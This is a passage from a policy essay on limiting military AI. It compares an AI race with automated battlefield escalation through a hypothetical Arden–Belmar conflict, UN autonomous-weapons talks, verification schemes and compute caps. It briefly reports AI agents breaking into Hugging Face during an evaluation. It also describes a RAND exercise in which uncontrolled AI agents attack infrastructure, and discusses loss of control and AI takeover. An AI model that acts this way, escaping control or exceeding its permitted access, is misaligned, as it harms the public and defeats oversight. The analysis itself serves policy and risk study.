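Under this rule, Belmar's drones could still have sunk Arden's boat. Arden's battery would then have waited for an officer, who could have called the boat's operators and learned about the steering. The rule would also apply to the target list if the targets were on another state's territory. A similar rule for cyber operations would have an officer approve a list of networks, and the software would pause for approval before going beyond them.

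The fifth clause is there because armed forces will not accept such delays in a war they are already fighting, and restrictions on use have often collapsed in wartime anyway. It may look like a loophole, but the restriction has to hold only for the first minutes or hours, while the leaders on both sides would still prefer not to fight.

How long the officer has depends mostly on distance. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to alert the officer, two minutes to check with the boat's operators and 30 seconds to send an order. A cruise missile fired from 50 kilometres away takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, which gives the officer just enough time. From 10 kilometres, the same missile would arrive in 40 seconds, so the battery would have to shoot it down automatically and leave the decision about hitting back until afterwards.

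The rule gives Belmar three minutes to act freely, and Arden might lose the battery as a result. An admiral would object to this, but the objection would be decisive only if Belmar could destroy most of Arden's forces in that time, and Arden can guard against that by spreading them out.

### Whether the rule should bind

The main forum for a binding treaty is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Its expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the latest draft for capturing much of the substance of the discussions, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

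On the last day of talks, in September, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post investigation. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that one would have required humans to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for China's state news agency, adds that others would have required systems to work predictably and reliably. The Americans and the Russians each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

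Opinions differ on what remained. The group's Dutch chair called it "a monumental result", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, while Austria's delegate said it fell well short of Austria's expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found it incomplete but good enough to start negotiating from.

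The agreed text still requires human judgement and control, but states disagree about what that means. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide what form control should take. If Arden and Belmar each did that, both could keep their standing orders and say they complied.

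In November, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do next. Support for a treaty was broad. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites a UN resolution on the subject that 163 countries had voted for in October.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By 3.30, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

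The experts now have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

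Bessent had praised the Shenzhen agreement on television the day before. The US government is apparently willing to say that humans should be involved, but objects to letting other countries define how.

| Commitment | Wording or content | Who accepted it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | States should be able to deactivate systems that misbehave | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | No |
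| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States and China | No |
| General Assembly resolution (2025) | Human oversight of AI in nuclear command and control | A large majority, over American and Russian opposition | No |
| White House visit (September 2026) | A dialogue and an incident channel; AI "under human control" | United States and China, in separate accounts | No |
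| UN experts' text (September 2026) | Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons | 128 states | No |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | No major operation "without a human being involved" | United States and China, according to Bessent | No |

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating it outside the convention, as states did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. The new treaty might still protect civilians by making autonomous weapons disreputable, but it would do little about a war between great powers. For that purpose, a rule accepted only by Arden and Belmar would be more useful than one accepted by every other state.

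Military units follow their own state's orders, whatever that state has promised abroad. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, contains provisions much like those that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN text. In June 2026, Trump gave officials 90 days to update the directive, and 谭 notes that no new version had appeared by late September. Rivals will learn more about American practice from the updated directive than from anything Bessent said in an interview.

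Leaders can issue such orders quickly but can withdraw them just as quickly. A binding agreement is harder to abandon when presidents change, and military lawyers take it more seriously when they write the orders. These advantages are a good reason to seek an agreement eventually, but they don't justify postponing the orders until one exists.

### Why inspection hardly works

An inspector who visits a Patriot battery can't tell from the launchers whether it is in automatic mode, and the crew can change the setting after the inspector has gone. A software update can likewise change the settings on thousands of drones overnight. Limits on chips are easier to verify in this respect, because a software update doesn't change the hardware.

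To verify restrictions by reading a weapon's software, inspectors would need to see all of it, confirm that the weapons run it, and return after every update. They would also learn what the weapon can recognise and how to fool it, which no armed force would willingly show a rival.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "dead zone" argument gives a general reason for this. They judge a technology by how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If military uses look different, a distant or brief inspection is enough. If they look the same, inspectors have to look closely, which exposes more secrets the more deeply the technology is integrated. AI's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and AI is deeply integrated, so inspections would have to be close and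 would expose many secrets.

If the proposed cartel kept military AI separate, inspectors could examine it without learning much about other AI systems. Rules on use might need only modest separation. For example, each armed drone could have a separate, very simple firing unit that works only after a person sends a signal. Inspectors could take that unit apart without seeing the software that finds targets. A state could still bypass the unit later, but it would have to modify every drone, and someone involved might reveal it.

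A full cartel looks much less likely. Armed forces want the best AI, which commercial laboratories build, and the Pentagon has been buying it from them. Each purchase makes the military and civilian versions harder to separate. The members would also have to trust each other not to cheat, and the cartel was supposed to make up for a lack of that trust.

### Checking afterwards

It is easier for an inspector to establish what a weapon did than to find out what it will do, which may be impossible. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to establish what a weapon did.

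Each time a weapon attacks, its owner stores a record of what the sensors showed, who gave the order and when. The owner keeps the record secret but sends an international body a short code calculated from it, called a hash. If anyone alters even one character of the record, the hash no longer matches. When somebody questions an attack, the owner hands over its record, and investigators check it against the hash.

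Suppose Belmar makes 400 attacks and in 20 of them nobody approved the shot. If investigators examine 50 records chosen at random, they have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. In practice Arden would do better, because it knows which attacks hit it and can ask about the suspicious ones. It also has the wreckage, so Belmar cannot deny that an attack happened.

The times in the records would be especially useful because they would show if an officer had approved 80 targets in four minutes. A promise of human involvement alone would not reveal this.

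Belmar could still forge a record before calculating the code. It would have to invent sensor data that matched whatever Arden's radars had recorded, which is difficult but possible. The records might also reveal the range of Belmar's sensors, so states would probably release them only to a neutral body, and some would refuse even that during a war.

The bigger limitation is that checks on an attack begin when the ship is already on fire, whereas inspectors who find a forbidden training run may have months before it becomes dangerous. Checks therefore cannot stop a flash escalation under way. They can prevent the next one, because a navy that must name an officer for every attack has to put one in the chain beforehand. They could also help end a crisis, if Arden could show Belmar within an hour that the boat's steering had failed.

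### Agreeing what to do about accidents

Some useful measures need no inspection because they restrict nothing. Lonergan argues that the September agreements between Washington and Beijing, which cover a dialogue and an incident channel, are confidence-building measures of this kind rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and nobody would verify or enforce them. They should be judged by whether they make each side's behaviour less opaque and lower the risk of an accidental clash.

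This is a sensible standard, and the channel might meet it. China has already acknowledged the problem in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, which warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. But the channel is useful only if China answers, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel also grew out of talks between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier who handles trade. Unless naval officers can use it directly, news of a steering fault would go to the wrong officials.

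A better model for the strait is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s following and harassing each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to stay well clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, and gave them signals to explain what they were doing. It also required each navy to report incidents to the other through its attachés, and officers met every year to discuss them. The agreement was binding on both countries but did not limit their forces, and Nixon did not need to send it to the Senate.

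Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement worked best against clashes that neither government wanted, which are the kind that matter here.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. For Arden and Belmar, it might contain these rules:

- Uncrewed craft broadcast who owns them and that nobody is aboard.
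- A craft that develops a fault or loses contact sends an automatic fault signal and stops.
- Craft keep a minimum distance from the other side's vessels, depending on their speed.
- Nobody aims weapons or targeting radar at the other side's craft to see how its software reacts.
- Duty officers telephone each other within five minutes of a collision or a shot, and exchange the records within a week.

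The minimum distance can be calculated from the boats' speed and the time their operators need to react. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 1.2 kilometres in a minute. If its operators need a minute to notice a fault and stop it, two such boats heading towards each other should keep at least 2.5 kilometres apart. Some straits may be too narrow for that, but at 10 knots about 600 metres would be enough. Each side can check the other's compliance by radar, so the rule falls outside the dead zone.

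The fault signal could have prevented the battle, because Belmar's drones would have received it before they classified the collision as a ramming. Arden could abuse it by ramming Belmar's boats on purpose and broadcasting a fault each time. Belmar would lose a few uncrewed boats before the pattern became obvious at the annual meeting, which is a small loss compared with a war.

Beijing might have a different objection. Chinese officials want American warships to stay away from China, and have long complained that safety rules make it easier for them to operate nearby. The two countries signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but in 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea, a risk the Chinese captain took deliberately. With uncrewed boats, both governments may be unaware of the risks their own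 software creates, which gives Beijing a reason to want such rules even where it wants the Americans gone.

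## Comparing the two dangers by likelihood and harm

A government with time and goodwill for only one kind of limit needs to know whether the war Arden's cabinet chose is more likely than the one that began with a steering fault, and which would be worse. Nobody has good data on either. Rough numbers still help, because people can agree on a phrase while having different odds in mind. As Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recount in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 a 30 per cent chance of success. They described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", and he reportedly took it to mean the odds were good.

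### Two chains of events

One way to compare the dangers is to break each into steps, estimate the chance of each step if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the chances. The figures below, all invented, cover Arden and Belmar over ten years and stop at the first use of a nuclear weapon.

| Step | Race and chosen war | Unintended escalation |
|---|---|---|
| The danger arises | 30% chance that leaders come to believe a rival's lead will be decisive | 3 serious crises |
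| It leads to violence | 5% chance that they attack | 10% of crises involve a serious automated incident |
| It goes nuclear | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of nuclear use | 0.3% | About 0.6% |

On these figures, escalation is twice as likely as the race to end in nuclear use. But if frightened leaders would attack 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the figure for the race rises to 1.2 per cent, making it the more likely of the two to end that way. The two are equal if leaders would attack 10 per cent of the time, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the true rate is above or below that.

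Each figure is the product of several inputs, so errors in the inputs also multiply. If every input might be three times too high or too low, the race figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 8 per cent, and the escalation figure from 0.02 to 15 per cent. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but even much narrower ranges would overlap.

The chains also differ in the opportunity they offer to learn from smaller incidents, which the totals do not show. There is a 27 per cent chance of at least one serious automated incident in the ten years, and nearly all such incidents stop short of nuclear use. Navies can learn from them, as the American and Soviet navies did from their collisions in the 1960s. An open attack on a rival's AI programme has only a 1.5 per cent chance of happening, but it may come without any smaller incident beforehand.

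An attack provoked by the race would also mean a war between great powers, even if it stayed conventional, as four in five of these hypothetical attacks do. A typical automated incident might sink a ship or two. Counting conventional deaths therefore makes the race look worse relative to battlefield escalation.

### What forecasters estimate

Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 2.4 and 0.5 per cent over ten years. Experts typically attributed 10 to 15 per cent of the risk to a war between the United States and China. By their estimates, the chance of such a war killing that many people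 with nuclear weapons is therefore about 0.3 per cent over ten years, whatever causes the war.

This provides a rough check on the invented figures of 0.3 per cent for the race and 0.6 per cent for escalation, once they are converted from the chance of nuclear use to the chance of 10 million deaths. The median expert would raise the 5 per cent forecast to 20 per cent on learning that somebody was going to set off a nuclear weapon deliberately by 2030, and to 15 per cent if the attacker wrongly believed it was already under attack. If a fifth of nuclear uses over the race and 15 per cent of those from escalation became catastrophes on this scale, the chances would be 0.06 and 0.09 per cent, or 0.15 per cent together.

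AI would then account for half of the nuclear risk between the United States and China. That is possible but rather high, so anyone who trusts these experts should probably lower some of the inputs. But combining medians this way is crude, and the survey came out in 2024, when AI was much weaker.

The survey also comes fairly close to ranking the two dangers, with separate questions about deliberate nuclear detonations and "inadvertent" ones, in which a state launches because it mistakenly thinks it is under attack. Experts thought an inadvertent detonation by 2030 slightly more likely than a deliberate one, at 1.3 per cent against 1.0. Superforecasters gave the deliberate kind a much higher probability, 0.5 per cent against 0.1. These categories don't quite match the two dangers, because a government might deliberately use a nuclear weapon late in a battle that nobody had chosen.

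None of these forecasts estimates the likelihood of an attack on a rival's AI programme or how often automated forces cause a serious incident in a crisis, so the invented figures for those steps have to stay.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that experts could fill the gaps. Carnegie's researchers held three workshops, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each group of 12 to 14 people considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from one level to the next: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state.

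For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis took place once a second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after eleven seconds on average, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Giving each step a 10 per cent chance produces an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each a 1 per cent chance produces 1 in 10 billion.

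The organisers hoped to learn whether some kinds of crisis were more dangerous than others, but the participants disagreed far too much to tell. Nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than anyone else. These results weaken any attempt to rank the two dangers by asking experts.

Surveys about AI in general are even harder to compare, because they define catastrophe so differently. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. That survey's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths but also a financial loss of $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death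 of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 1 per cent if AI advanced rapidly and 0.08 per cent if it advanced slowly.

### How bad each war would be

If a war began by accident, both governments would probably want to stop it. Arden's cabinet attacked because it thought its country's survival was at stake, so it might be more willing to keep fighting. If 40 per cent of nuclear wars over the race became all-out wars, and only 20 per cent of accidental ones did, each danger would carry a 0.12 per cent chance of all-out nuclear war, and the gap in the table would disappear.

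One could also argue the opposite. Arden could truthfully announce that it was attacking only data centres, whereas two governments surprised by a battle at 3.25 in the morning might each fear losing their missiles within minutes.

The Carnegie workshops do not settle this. In about two-thirds of cases, participants' estimates implied that a nuclear war would more likely end after the first regional use than at any higher level. But participants disagreed about whether the crisis that started the war would affect the chances of controlling it. In 18 of the 39 sets of answers, those chances followed the same pattern in all four crises, while in the other 21 the pattern depended on the crisis.

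### Harms of racing that need no war

So far this comparison has considered only war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even for a country that won it without fighting. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, the main reason people give for racing, which is that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state's armed forces. It then shows what else would follow if that were true.

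An AI system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too, so it would be a disaster for the country that built it if people lost control of the system and could no longer stop or correct it. Loss of control would also be more likely. To produce a decisive lead, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to copy it or interfere, which would leave its developers very little time to check that their safety methods still worked. A race would add pressure to skip those checks.

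Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument is also weaker if a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is as unlikely as it seems. But if two governments believe such an advantage is possible, even wrongly, they could still rush to get it first and build an AI system they cannot control.

The other harm is lasting domination by whichever state gains a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman are more concerned about the winning country itself, where the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. They think this could make a coup much easier and might end liberal democracy in the United States, which the race is supposed to protect. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts see some risk of this kind even without a race. If AI advances rapidly, they give a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least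 two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

To see how much these harms matter to the ranking, suppose that a race in earnest has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of control over AI as deadly as a nuclear war, and a 3 per cent chance of leaving one power in lasting control of the world. These invented figures apply only in the 30 per cent of cases where leaders believe a lead will be decisive.

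| Harms counted | Race | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use only | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Also loss of control | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Also lasting domination | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Including loss of control reverses the ranking. But the 2 per cent should cover only the risk that racing adds. If a careful programme would have a 1 per cent chance of losing control anyway, racing adds one percentage point, and the two dangers are equal at 0.6 per cent.

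Published figures suggest that this harm could easily be larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent if progress is rapid and 1 per cent if it is slow. These forecasts cover all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and a race is only one possible reason for rapid progress. But if loss of control in a race accounted for a tenth of the difference between the two forecasts, it would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk, and each such catastrophe would kill at least 80 times as many people as the 10 million in the nuclear survey.

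How heavily to count domination, if at all, depends more on values than on evidence. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than any chance of ending humanity. Governments that put sovereignty first, as the Lowy Institute commentary expects, would take nearly the opposite view. The identity of the dominant power and what it would do with its position also matter a good deal.

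As in the earlier racing models, a larger shared danger also makes a treaty easier to keep. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds one in nine, and inspectors would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

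The result depends on the assumption that winning alone is almost worthless. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be at least 50 per cent confident in the other. A government that thinks it can control whatever it builds will put the value of winning alone closer to 9.

### The best case for each ranking

Katzke and Futerman make a good case for putting the race first. They argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought they might still win. If the rivals do not understand the stakes, there is little reason to race against them. Hiding the project is unrealistic because its data centres are so large. If the rivals think they can win, the race is too close for anybody to slow down for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a wargame in which the countries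 that were losing the race regularly went to war, though players in a wargame do not face the real consequences of their decisions.

Some of the forecasters Williams and colleagues surveyed would also rank accidents second. They expected reviews meant to prevent accidental nuclear use to reduce the risk only a little, because they thought accidents contributed little to it.

The case for putting escalation first requires no forecast about superintelligence. Armed forces already have automated weapons, and an AI error has already led to preparations to intercept a Chinese ship. Biddle accused the technology industry of missing this kind of danger.

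The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, including 42 experts on nuclear and similar weapons. When those 42 were asked for the three greatest risks to nuclear weapon systems, 62 per cent included wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and the same share included people trusting machines too much when short of time. More than a third of all respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating that nobody gave to any other risk. This is evidence that many specialists take escalation seriously, but the question about nuclear systems did not ask them to weigh it against a race for decisive advantage.

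The survey by Williams and colleagues gives this side some further support. The median participant would not have raised the forecast of a nuclear catastrophe even if missile submarines had become significantly less reliable by 2030. But Arden feared losing its submarines, and its cabinet might worry more about that than a panel of forecasters would.

Over the next few years, battlefield escalation seems somewhat more likely than the race to cause a nuclear war, because the weapons and the crises already exist and leaders do not yet appear to expect a decisive lead. But the race looks like the greater danger to anyone who thinks hurried development adds more than about one percentage point to the chance of losing control of AI, or who expects a breakthrough that would frighten a rival. Many informed people hold at least one of these views.

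### Where the dangers meet

Some of the most likely wars would involve both dangers, because sabotage of an AI project might look like the start of a war. If Belmar's data centres fail, its officers cannot tell whether Arden wants to delay a training run or to blind them before an attack, especially if some of the same computers run military software. Suppose that leaders who fear a decisive lead order sabotage 40 per cent of the time, that the victim takes it for the start of a war and responds with force in 10 per cent of those cases, and that 20 per cent of the resulting wars go nuclear. With the same 30 per cent chance of the fear arising, the chance of nuclear war through sabotage is 0.24 per cent, nearly as high as through open attack. MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, would make this kind of war more likely unless states could reliably tell sabotage from preparations for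 war.

Fear of a rival's lead might also push a state to automate its retaliation. If Arden thinks Belmar could soon destroy its command posts, it has a reason to let its batteries fire without waiting for orders. If that automation raised the share of crises with a serious automated incident from 10 to 20 per cent, the risk from escalation would double to 1.2 per cent. A credible limit on Belmar's laboratory could prevent that increase even if it didn't cover coastal batteries.

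Finally, a government might mistake an AI system's misbehaviour for an attack by another state. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, without orders from any government.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how American policymakers might react to something much worse. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

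RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, with about 50 participants in all. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In every run, they spent much of the first half on who had done it, because the answer changed almost everything:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
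- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI system was acting by itself, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with the networks. A wrong guess about the attacker could therefore start a war and lose the best chance of containing the AI. The participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

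The exercise can't show how likely such a mistake is. Its designers chose a scenario in which an AI system was to blame, and nobody played the Chinese government, which would have been guessing too. But it does show why speed is dangerous. The officials got their answer after a week, while software with permission to retaliate would have picked a culprit within seconds.

Both kinds of limit could help with this problem. A use restriction that requires a person to approve any retaliation gives investigators time to work. Inspectors with access to a laboratory's records might confirm that its agents had escaped, and the two governments could then share that finding through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Without such records, a government's claim that its AI acted on its own would be hard to believe, because a guilty government would say the same thing.

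### Dividing the effort

If a disaster would require both a race for decisive advantage and escalation on the battlefield, an effective limit on either would prevent it. Whether governments should divide their effort equally between the two limits depends on how much the first half of the effort achieves.

The table assumes that putting all the effort into one kind of limit removes 80 per cent of the danger it addresses, and that half the effort removes 60 per cent because the easiest steps come first. It uses the earlier figures for nuclear use and treats sabotage that a rival mistakes for war as the joint path.

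| Where the effort goes | Race alone | Escalation alone | Joint path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.24% | 1.14% |
| All on compute and laboratory limits | 0.06% | 0.60% | 0.05% | 0.71% |
| All on use restrictions | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.47% |
| Half on each | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.04% | 0.40% |

Dividing the effort works best here. But if half the effort removed only 40 per cent of each danger, a combined 0.63 per cent would remain, and the government would do better to put all its effort into use restrictions.

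For use restrictions, the easy steps probably come first, since ordering coastal batteries to wait for an officer takes little effort and prevents a good deal of harm. Compute limits may work the other way, because an inspection system that misses a hidden site with 100,000 chips is worth very little, however much effort went into it. A government that can manage only part of a compute limit should therefore choose a part that is useful by itself, such as a reliable count of the chips in the largest data centres, over a training cap that nobody can check.

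Adding the 0.6 per cent for loss of control reverses the ranking of the two policies when each is used alone. Compute limits alone would then leave a risk of 0.83 per cent and use restrictions alone 1.07 per cent, while an even division between them would leave 0.64 per cent. The disagreement about non-war harms therefore matters most to a government that can adopt only one of the two.

Few governments are in that position. Chip inspections need engineers and trade officials, while firing rules need naval officers and military lawyers, so the two compete mainly for leaders' attention and the rival's willingness to agree. The rival's willingness may be scarcer. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, but gave it only a 15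 per cent chance of being created, so the expected reduction is about 4 per cent. A compute treaty that would halve the risk would have a smaller expected effect if its chance of adoption were below about 7 per cent.

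## Deciding when each limit must be in force

A limit that both rivals would accept can still come too late. A compute limit has three deadlines, and if it misses any of them it may never work. It must take effect before leaders believe that a lead is about to become decisive, because after that the state behind may attack and the state ahead will see little reason to sign. It must also take effect before better training methods make the cap irrelevant, and before chips are too dispersed to count.

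A use restriction should be in force before the next crisis, but if it comes too late for that one, it can still help in the one after. At the invented rate of three serious crises in ten years, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent in the next year and 45 per cent within two years. Firing orders that took two years to issue would miss a fifth of the decade's crises on average and keep four fifths of their benefit, though a missed crisis might be the one that leads to war. A compute limit, by contrast, might be worth nothing if it took effect two years after Belmar's laboratory pulled ahead.

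### How quickly a cap wears out

Suppose a dangerous capability needs a training run of 10^27 operations with today's methods, and a treaty caps runs at 10^26. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same capability needs 3.3 × 10^26 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. It drops below the cap about a month later:

log(10^27 ÷ 10^26) ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The true rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several estimates close to three. One, based on the cost of running models of a fixed ability, is 3.2, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6.8. In February, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was about 10, including improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

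*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates this progress at 16× or 60× per year, depending on how it averages the data. At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates only 1.6× per year, for models of fixed size trained on fixed data.

For a cap that takes effect on 1 January 2027, these rates give very different dates:

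| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10^26 fails | Cap of 10^24 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Late 2031 | 2041 |
| 3 times | Early 2029 | Spring 2033 |
| 10 times | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| 16 times | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60 times | Summer 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The lower cap, which is the one in the draft treaty, lasts three times as long at any rate.

A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most gains so far have favoured very large training runs. In one comparison Ho describes, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Developers barred from larger runs could not get gains of that kind. MIRI's figures also describe how fast developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, which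 is probably easier than getting there first.

But Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, some of it written by existing models, and a cap that lets everyone keep running those models would not stop this. AI is also speeding up the research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate. If methods improved at double the usual pace, a yearly factor of three would become nine, and the cap of 10^26 would fail in January 2028 instead of early 2029. A government should probably plan on a cap of that size lasting one to two years.

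A cap gains even less time than this, because developers would have needed some time to reach the dangerous capability anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, after growing about fivefold a year. If the largest runs are exactly at the cap when the treaty starts and methods improve threefold a year, developers would reach the capability in 25 months. Without the treaty, their runs would also keep growing and they would reach it in 10 months, so the cap gains 15 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, it gains only 5 months.

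Governments can lower the cap every year as methods improve, but this works only while the dangerous runs are too big to hide. A thousand hidden chips would need 79 years to perform 10^27 operations. If methods improve threefold each year, those chips could match the capability of such a run in one year by about the end of 2030. If methods improve tenfold each year, they could do so by late 2028.

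### Before the chips scatter

Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though American data centres still hold most of the total. Whether a treaty works depends on how many chips nobody can find, and that number can grow even as its share of the total falls, if the total rises fast enough. Widespread dispersal may also be impossible to reverse. Negotiations could make the problem worse, since a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

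There would be no obvious sign that the deadline for putting a limit in force had passed. Nobody knows how many chips can go missing before a limit would no longer work. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The best open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Barnett therefore recommends acting early on measures that impose little burden now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips. Both measures would keep a later cap possible, and neither would stop anyone from training a model.

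### When AGI might arrive

The deadline for limits that address leaders' beliefs depends on forecasts of AGI, although leaders could become alarmed well before AGI exists. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several forecasts that people revised in November.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps, political scientist | September 2025 | AGI in 15 to 30 years, so between 2040 and 2055 |
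| Miles Brundage, AI policy researcher | September 2025 | By the end of 2027, computers do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI probably surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027; 35–65% chance that it can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months |
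| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |

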